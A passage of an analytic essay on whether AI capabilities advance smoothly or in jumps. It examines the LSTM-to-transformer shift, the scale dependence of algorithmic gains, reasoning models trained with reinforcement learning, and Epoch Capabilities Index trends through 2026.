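The odds of success, *s*/(1 − *s*) for a score *s*, grew at a fairly steady rate, although on the percentage scale this looks like a leap from nothing to most of the test in under six months. The odds rose from 0.005 to 0.43 in about four months and then to 1.68 in six weeks, roughly a threefold increase per month in the first period and slightly less in the second. Three results from two developers can't establish a trend, and someone who tries enough scales will usually find one on which progress looks steady. But these results do show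 that a rapid rise through the middle of a percentage scale is weak evidence of a sudden change in the underlying ability.

AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity is also hard to apply here, because the test had no history before March. Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose at about its usual rate. A single new test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while the average across many tests rises steadily, because scores on different tests rise at different times.

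### Choosing what to forecast

Loss is a good measure for planning a training run but not for comparing models from different companies. It depends on the text and the tokenizer, and it doesn't account for the software around the model or most training after pretraining. Kwa's appeal to scaling laws therefore supports the claim that loss improves continuously, but loss is only loosely related to what worried Ruthenis. Ruthenis was right that lower perplexity does not guarantee usefulness, but because the link between them is uncertain, a model with lower perplexity could be either more or less useful than expected.

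The right measure depends on the decision. A company that wants an AI system to do a long task unsupervised needs the strict success rate, which can rise quickly. A government worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to success over many attempts, since an attacker can fail 99 times and still do harm. That measure rises earlier, so a government that waited for a high success rate on the first attempt would recognize the danger too late.

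For long tasks, a forecaster can sometimes do better by tracking reliability per step. Suppose a model initially gets each step right 99% of the time, and its error rate per step halves every year. Its success rate on a 1,000-step task is 0.004% at the start, 0.7% after one year, 8% after two, 29% after three and 54% after four. The final score barely moves at first and then rises rapidly, but a forecaster who measured the steps would see steady improvement throughout and could work out in the first year roughly when the model would become useful.

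## From LSTMs to transformers: one large change of architecture

After 2017 the transformer replaced the LSTM as the usual architecture for language models. This is the hardest case for Kwa's argument, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models' training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to this one change. Yet the performance of language models over those years shows no obvious leap.

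### How the two architectures work

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory, which is a list of numbers *c*. At each token it updates the memory by

new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *g*,

where *g* is the information from the current token. The network computes *f* and *i*, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the token and its own previous output. They set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to store.

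This design has two weaknesses. The memory has a fixed size, however long the text is. The network also can't process a token until it has finished the one before, so a chip that can perform thousands of operations at once is idle for much of the training time.

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. From each list it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update a token, it compares the token's query with the key of each token *j* up to and including that one, and adds up their values with weights *w*:

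output = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and the weights sum to 1. Within a layer, no token has to wait for the result of the previous one, so the training code can process a whole text in parallel.

Researchers reached this design in steps. Attention appeared about three years before the transformer, as an addition to recurrent networks such as the LSTM. It let a network that translated a sentence word by word use every word of the original instead of relying on its memory. Self-attention then applied the same operation within a single text. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made very deep networks trainable. The transformer combined these ideas, removed recurrence, and ran several attention operations side by side in each layer.

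In the LessWrong discussion, Ruthenis gave the change from fully connected networks to transformers as an example of a gap between designs. Kwa replied that this change took many inventions, and that at most the step from the LSTM to the transformer could count as a single invention. Another participant thought the switch to neural machine translation, which began in 2014, was a better example of a break. Neural networks worked quite differently from the complicated hand-designed systems they replaced, and quickly overtook them.

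### The earlier estimate of steady progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a given model size *N* and amount of text *D* are worth more each year:

effective *N* = *N* e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and effective *D* = *D* e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)),

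where *Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ a reference year. By their estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000. (Gundlach and colleagues treat the figure as covering 2012 to 2023.)

The formula behind this number assumes steady progress by giving all models the same exponential improvement over time, but many people took the number to describe a steady flow of new ideas. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data, and they warned that some innovations help only at large scale.

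To test whether the rate of progress had changed, they also allowed it to differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but only slightly faster after the other years they tried. They concluded that the evidence for a drastic acceleration was weak and that their test could have missed a smaller one.

In a separate fit, they estimated the transformer's own gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. By this estimate, the transformer was a major advance, equal to nearly two years of progress, but it accounted for about 20% of the total progress on a logarithmic scale.

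### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the other four fifths. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of the numbers) before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
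| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

They then undid four of these changes together, leaving the optimizer unchanged, which gave what they call a retro transformer, close to the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. With the switch from the LSTM included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

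They explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The 2026 experiment on training data found a similar overlap between better text and better recipes.

A total of 7.9 is far below the earlier estimate of 22,000. Either that estimate was badly wrong, or something makes the gains much larger in large training runs.

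### An advantage that grows with compute

To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on web text, with up to 29 million and about 20 million parameters respectively. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

- modern transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 / *C*^0.093
- retro transformer: reducible loss = 74.9 / *C*^0.089
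- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 / *C*^0.067

The modern and retro transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the small changes lower the curve without making it much steeper. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM.

Setting the first and third formulas equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

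| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, so the transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, like the Chinchilla correction. Only the first row is within the range of the LSTM runs, which ended at around 10¹⁷ FLOP.

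Extending the curves to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360. The logarithms of the factors give each one's share:

| Source | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| All the small changes | About 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |

Two changes therefore accounted for 88% of the reconstructed progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was less gradual than smooth trends suggest, with a few large transitions separated by years of small adjustments.

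Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations they didn't study could explain the gap. Even if small changes explained all of it, the transformer would still account for 59% of progress and small changes for 28%.

This distribution differs from the speedrun's, where no record contributed more than 14% of the early gains. If the logarithmic gains from six independent improvements followed an exponential distribution, the chance of the largest contributing 72% or more of the total would be about 1%. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gundlach and colleagues chose famous innovations to study and left out many minor ones. But it counts against Kwa's premise that improvements become small once researchers have used up the easy ones, since the transformer appeared after decades of work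 on neural networks for language.

### How one change can look like steady progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives a simple example of how scale dependence affects the statistics. Suppose the transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers switch to it in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. A researcher who compares each year's models with LSTMs will find a further tenfold gain over the seven years, about 39% a year, although nobody has improved the algorithms since the switch.

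Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own curves. They imagine a series of identical modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues put this design's advantage over an ordinary "dense" transformer at a constant factor of 2.

- Measured against LSTMs, efficiency grows by about 63% a year.
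- Measured against dense transformers, it doesn't grow at all.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first, measured against LSTMs, shows how quickly an abandoned technology is falling behind. Forecasters usually want to know how much less compute next year's recipe will need than this year's, and the first figure doesn't measure that.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. To check their main result, Ho and colleagues picked three well-known models and tracked the compute that later models needed to match them. That compute halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher.

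Anson Ho, the first author of the earlier study, has largely accepted the criticism. Writing for Epoch AI, he says that nearly all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they attributed gains from better data and from scaling up a few innovations to a succession of new algorithms. One commenter on Byrnes's post was less sure that the earlier method makes this mistake. The data include many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute, so in principle a statistical fit could separate the effect of newer methods from that of more compute. The commenter added that time and compute are strongly correlated in the data, so their effects are hard to separate in practice.

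### How large a jump the transformer caused

Kwa used Epoch's chart of performance over time to argue that the transformer brought no discontinuity. He saw at most a change in slope of less than a factor of two, which might come from a change in how Epoch measured performance. He thought transformers were better able to use the compute that developers had begun to add, and that their success persuaded people to invest more.

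The fitted curves match his claim about the slope. If compute grows at a constant rate, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls 1.39 times as fast with transformers as with LSTMs (0.093/0.067).

They also allow an estimate of the jump. Extended downwards, the two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP. Above that point the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is

(*C* / 10¹³)^0.39.

If compute grows steadily and developers adopt the transformer *n* years after passing the crossing point, the loss immediately drops by as much as it would have fallen in 0.39*n* more years with LSTMs. If they adopt it at the crossing point, the loss does not jump and only its slope changes.

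At 10¹⁸ FLOP, about the scale at which the transformer appeared, the gain is 91-fold. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for frontier compute. At that rate, frontier compute had passed the crossing point eight years earlier, and the jump is worth about three years of compute growth, too little to rank as moderate on AI Impacts' scale. The jump would be smaller still if LSTM recipes were also improving at the time. On a chart of loss, it would appear as a modest fall from about 4.4 to 3.7.

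A jump of three years should still be visible in good data, and Kwa saw none. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 corresponds to only 1.4 years of compute growth, and the records may be too noisy to show a jump that small. Their formula also assumes that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so its estimated advantage can grow only slightly with compute. In their fit, the gain is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵.

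Ruthenis guessed that a new approach takes over as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Attention fits this, since it was a useful addition to recurrent networks for three years before it replaced them. The complete transformer fits less well. If the curves are right, it was already much better than the old approach when it was first built, and performance still improved fairly smoothly because even a large gain in compute efficiency lowers the loss only a little.

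The jump would have been larger if the transformer had been discovered later. If nobody had found it until developers were training LSTMs with 10²³ FLOP, the gain would have been about 7,900-fold, or six years of compute growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such a long delay is unlikely, because a scale-dependent improvement becomes easier to notice as compute grows. By 2026, for example, even a badly built transformer would have beaten the best LSTM by a wide margin.

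Kwa's conclusion is therefore better supported in this case than his reasons for it. Loss fell fairly gradually even though one improvement was enormous, because most of that improvement's benefit came as compute grew. The sources of progress were not independent either, if the transformer's success attracted some of the money that paid for the compute.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of the reconstructed gain depends on the gap between two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25% in each direction. With the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't fix the curves to any measurement, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is less informative because it includes curves that don't match the experimental results. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still supplied most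 of the progress in every version. If the total were 485 and the other factors were unchanged, the transformer's share would be 63%.

In his post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which the gains become enormous, and that the exponents might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a study of translation models that found little difference between transformers and a hybrid with LSTM parts.

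Poor settings may also have worsened the LSTM's results. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their tests, switching off dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Finding better settings at larger sizes could make its curve steeper. But the experiments could also understate the benefit of transformers, because the models read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers probably have a greater advantage on long texts. The comparison also measures operations rather than time, so it leaves out the time that transformers save by processing tokens in parallel.

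The share of the small changes is uncertain for similar reasons. Their combined gain is 1.33 according to the fitted curves but 2.7 according to the individual training runs. The exponents of the retro and modern transformers are close, but if the difference between them is real, the combined gain would roughly double from 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP.

Mixture-of-experts may be a third large change. Gundlach and colleagues used figures from other papers and treated its gain as a constant factor of at most 2. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the transformer's share of the total is smaller, but progress still came mainly from a few changes.

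A commenter on Byrnes's post listed fifteen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments leave out. One of the paper's authors replied that most of these are outside its scope, because it is meant to explain an estimate that ends in the first half of 2023. The experiments also did not compare training data or include training after pretraining. The paper therefore shows that progress in pretraining loss was concentrated, but not whether progress in usefulness was too.

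### Progress since the transformer

Byrnes estimates that, apart from data and hardware-specific programming, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 together amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of up to 3 to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2 to other changes. He says that he wrote quickly and isn't an expert in training language models.

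Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, Karpathy's cheap replacement for GPT-2. Both models are transformers, so the change from LSTMs doesn't affect the comparison. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they describe the kind of progress Kwa had in mind, in which several sources contribute and none dominates.

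In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses that efficiency improves much faster, about fourfold a year. He says that AI companies often find 1.2-fold gains, sometimes find twofold gains, and occasionally find a tenfold gain, all approximate figures. A tenfold gain equals nearly 13 gains of 1.2-fold compounded, so even on his account a few discoveries could account for much of the progress. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements in hardware or data as algorithmic progress.

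If most gains depend on scale, progress should slow when compute stops growing. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at the growing compute frontier with a 155-fold gain for a model held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and most of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A legal limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back AI for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply. Forethought adds that larger computers might make possible kinds of improvement that nobody can find today, so past rates are a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

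Byrnes draws a conclusion opposite to Kwa's. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and asks how long its developers would need to make it efficient. He thinks the history of language models suggests that people get close to the best version of an approach soon after they find it, which would make a sudden takeoff more likely. If improvement normally takes thousands of small discoveries, the new approach would instead start out weak and progress slowly.

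The retro transformer partly supports his view, since at small scale it was already within a factor of 1.33 of the modern one. But he also expects the new approach to need little compute and no large training dataset. The transformer's history doesn't support that, because most of its advantage appeared only after developers had spent years building larger computers.

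## Reasoning models: a new training method and the trend since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They were still transformers, and the main change was that developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily after pretraining. Developers were already testing on dozens of benchmarks by then, so the effect of this change on performance is easier to measure than the effect of the transformer.

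### How the training works

Reinforcement learning is simplest on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward *r* of 1 or 0.
3. The training code makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for the group, and less likely if it was below.

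In a common version of the method, the parameters move in the direction

Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *P*(attemptᵢ),

where *r̄* is the average reward and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the whole attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems of the right difficulty.

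The program checks only the final answer, so nobody has to specify how the model should reason. Attempts succeed more often when the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach, so training makes these habits more common and its reasoning gets longer.

Coding tasks need more preparation. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project makes them from code changes published on GitHub. A change becomes a task only if at least one test fails without it, all the failing tests pass with it, and it breaks nothing that worked before. Of about 450,000 changes, 21,336 became tasks. The model must write its own change that passes the tests. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. AI developers buy many other kinds of task.

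### Two new uses of compute

Developers can now use compute for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and they or their customers can use more of it for each answer.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the first of these in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve,

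*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*),

where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ the success rate at the start, *A* the ceiling, *B* the steepness and *M* the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% at *M*, 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while many others only helped the model approach it sooner.

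The curves were regular enough to forecast the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages. So with a fixed method, reinforcement learning improves a model about as smoothly as pretraining does. But the gains level off, and further progress then requires better methods, harder tasks or a better pretrained model.

The return on longer answers also diminishes. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 43 on a combined index at its low reasoning setting, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at the maximum.

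### The gain in pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they assumed was GPT-4o with reasoning training. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute.

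The compute-equivalent gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, it was around 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

Ho and Berg estimated how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users can turn long reasoning on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it off, the gain was about half as large on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3. This split is imprecise because even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

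The total is also very uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed which models share a base, and the method does not account for other improvements made at the same time. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. A factor of 10 exceeds the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but is far below the 352 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed at 2023 scale.

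A tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years of growth in effective compute. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho has since guessed that better algorithms and data, including those used after pretraining, cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, a tenfold gain from reasoning would equal one year of software progress.

### The size of the jump

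The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a separate check. It draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts systems that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

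In the edition that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 130.0 in June 2024. By December, o1 had reached 142.7, a rise of 12.7 points in six months, compared with about 4 points in the previous fifteen.

The size of the jump by AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the half-year that passed, depends on which earlier period sets the rate:

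| Earlier rate | Points a year | Rise, in years of earlier progress | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| The same, with an older score of 125.8 for GPT-4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Trend for models without reasoning, 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trend from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. This rate is probably fairer than the first two, because they start from GPT-4, an unusually strong model that led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. A rate measured from such a peak is too low. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the lower end, the rate from the first two records would be 7.3 points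 a year instead of 3.0, and the jump would shrink to about 1.3 years.

None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Even at the slowest rate, o1 would have needed a score of about 161.5 to meet it, which no model reached until April 2026. The calculation also makes the jump look larger by combining two steps, since o1-mini had already raised the record to 136.6 in September 2024, about half of the total rise.

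OpenAI's lead was also short. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from China, reached 139.7 in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 at the end of March. Anyone worried that one company might pull far ahead may find the speed of this imitation more reassuring than the size of the jump.

These calculations assume that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing between scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a different but equally defensible scale could make the rise to o1 look larger or smaller relative to the years before it.

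### A jump and a change of slope

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability, fitting each curve to earlier results and testing how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

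In Epoch AI's later data, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 when o1-mini appeared, and the line for other models stood at 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points is about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line then rises by about 14 points a year, and the other line by about 6. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. Only a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump, and the rest from the steeper slope.

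Kwa expected a moderately different architecture to speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A new training method seems to have sped it up by a factor of about 2.2 without a new architecture. That is still far below the eightfold rise that Ruthenis's scenario requires.

### How much of the change came from reasoning

The trend line for non-reasoning models is a poor guide to how fast AI would have progressed without reasoning models, because non-reasoning models did not improve at a steady rate. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the next year, ending with GPT-4.5. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models did in that second year. Much of the acceleration therefore also occurred in models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, although some of these may have been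 trained on text written by reasoning models.

The date of the change weakly supports this reading. Epoch AI found a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with a 90% interval ending in August 2024. But the analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not represent a jump. A real jump in September would have moved the estimated break to an earlier date.

Another measure shows a smaller step at first. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the figures that Epoch AI used, this length was 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 22 minutes for o1-preview in September. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

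Epoch AI lists several changes that happened within the same few months: heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer, and models writing out their reasoning. The index can't separate their effects. Still, a jump of 1 to 1.5 years is close to the 1.7 years implied by Ho and Berg's factor of 10. Reasoning training probably explains most of the jump and a smaller share of the change in slope.

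### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In 2025, the main source of OpenAI's progress shifted from larger pretraining runs to the training that follows pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February, was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, and it scored 137.6 on the index, 5 points below o1. GPT-5, released in August, scored 150.0, though it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In a newsletter collected under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Edelman, Denain and colleagues explain that OpenAI had focused on scaling up the training after pretraining, using a smaller model.

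Kourabi and Patel go further, claiming that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's pretrained base, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came entirely from later training. The last GPT-4o of 2024 scored 129.4, so if they are right, OpenAI added more than 20 points without a new base model. Kourabi and Patel offer no public evidence for the claim, and Ho and Berg think it very possible that o3 used GPT-4.1, a newer model that scored 137.5, in which case o3 still scored nearly 10 points higher than its base.

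This is good evidence for Kwa's view that many sources make progress steadier. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI had problems with pretraining during this period, yet the industry's best results kept improving at about the same rate. A developer that could improve its models only through pretraining would have stalled. But having many sources protected OpenAI less than a long list of them suggests, since its progress seems to have depended mainly on one source for over a year.

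The substitution also looks temporary. Edelman and her co-authors predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute again, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to large investments in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

### The index through 2026

Records since o1 have stayed close to a straight line. The trend in this table is the one that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 records by reasoning models up to June 2026:

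| Model | Date | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |

Nobody set a record in July or August, and by the end of the summer the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. Astra then raised it to 1.7 points above the line, a gap equal to about six weeks of progress at the current rate. The line was fitted without Astra's score, so the score is a real test of the forecast, and it falls well within the 90% range of 162 to 171.

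A change in the rate of progress would take longer to notice than a sudden jump in scores. If progress had slowed in June 2026 to 10 points a year, Astra's expected score would have been only about 1 point lower, which is less than scores usually differ from the trend line.

### The cost of scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that improving a model with reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write ten thousand tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

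Ord compared two charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with the model. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

Such increases were feasible at first because developers started with so little post-training compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. A developer that starts at 5% can increase post-training compute twentyfold while less than doubling total training compute. The next twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Part of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain from scaling up a stage of training that initially used little compute.

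Longer answers also cost more every time the model is used. Ho and Berg report that long reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long. By contrast, a model pretrained with ten times the compute would be about 3.2 times as large under the Chinchilla rule, so each token would cost roughly 3.2 times as much. Reasoning saves a great deal of training compute, but the higher cost of use offsets some of that saving.

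The index shows no slowdown so far, but this doesn't refute Ord, who predicts one only after reinforcement learning has become a large part of the budget. Developers may find more efficient methods before then. Epoch AI notes that companies publish too little about their compute after pretraining to establish how fast it is growing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much more it can grow cheaply.

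### Whether the gains are narrow

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and the measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Its fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

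Ho and Berg looked for the same pattern across all the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks. Reasoning made almost no difference on about a tenth of them, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions included a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the differences, because several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers. But people who design benchmarks prefer questions with clear answers, so even a broad set of benchmarks overrepresents the tasks on which reasoning training helps most.

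Models have also improved at tasks that resemble real jobs. GDPval, an OpenAI test, contains more than a thousand tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides. Experts compare each result with a professional's. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. Developers can train models for such tasks by paying specialists to write detailed marking schemes, though this is slower and more expensive than checking the answer to an arithmetic problem.

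## AI systems doing AI research: whether all sources could speed up together

AI systems now do part of AI research, which is a problem for Kwa's argument. Having many sources makes progress steadier only if they don't all speed up together, and one better model could improve training recipes, training text and chip designs at once.

Suppose that the yearly contributions of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. With *n* sources, the relative fluctuation in progress is

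√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

times as large as with a single source. For sixteen sources, the quarter that applies when they are independent rises to 40% if ρ is 0.1 and to 73% if ρ is 0.5, and no number of extra sources can bring it below √ρ.

But a common cause can speed up progress without producing a jump. Suppose AI improves at its usual rate this year and the rate then doubles every year. The fourth year from now would bring 16 years of progress at today's rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of 15 years when extrapolating from today's rate, but only one year when extrapolating from the previous year's rate. Someone who measured AI every month would see only small steps. Such acceleration could still leave people with very little time to react.

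### Agents in the speedrun

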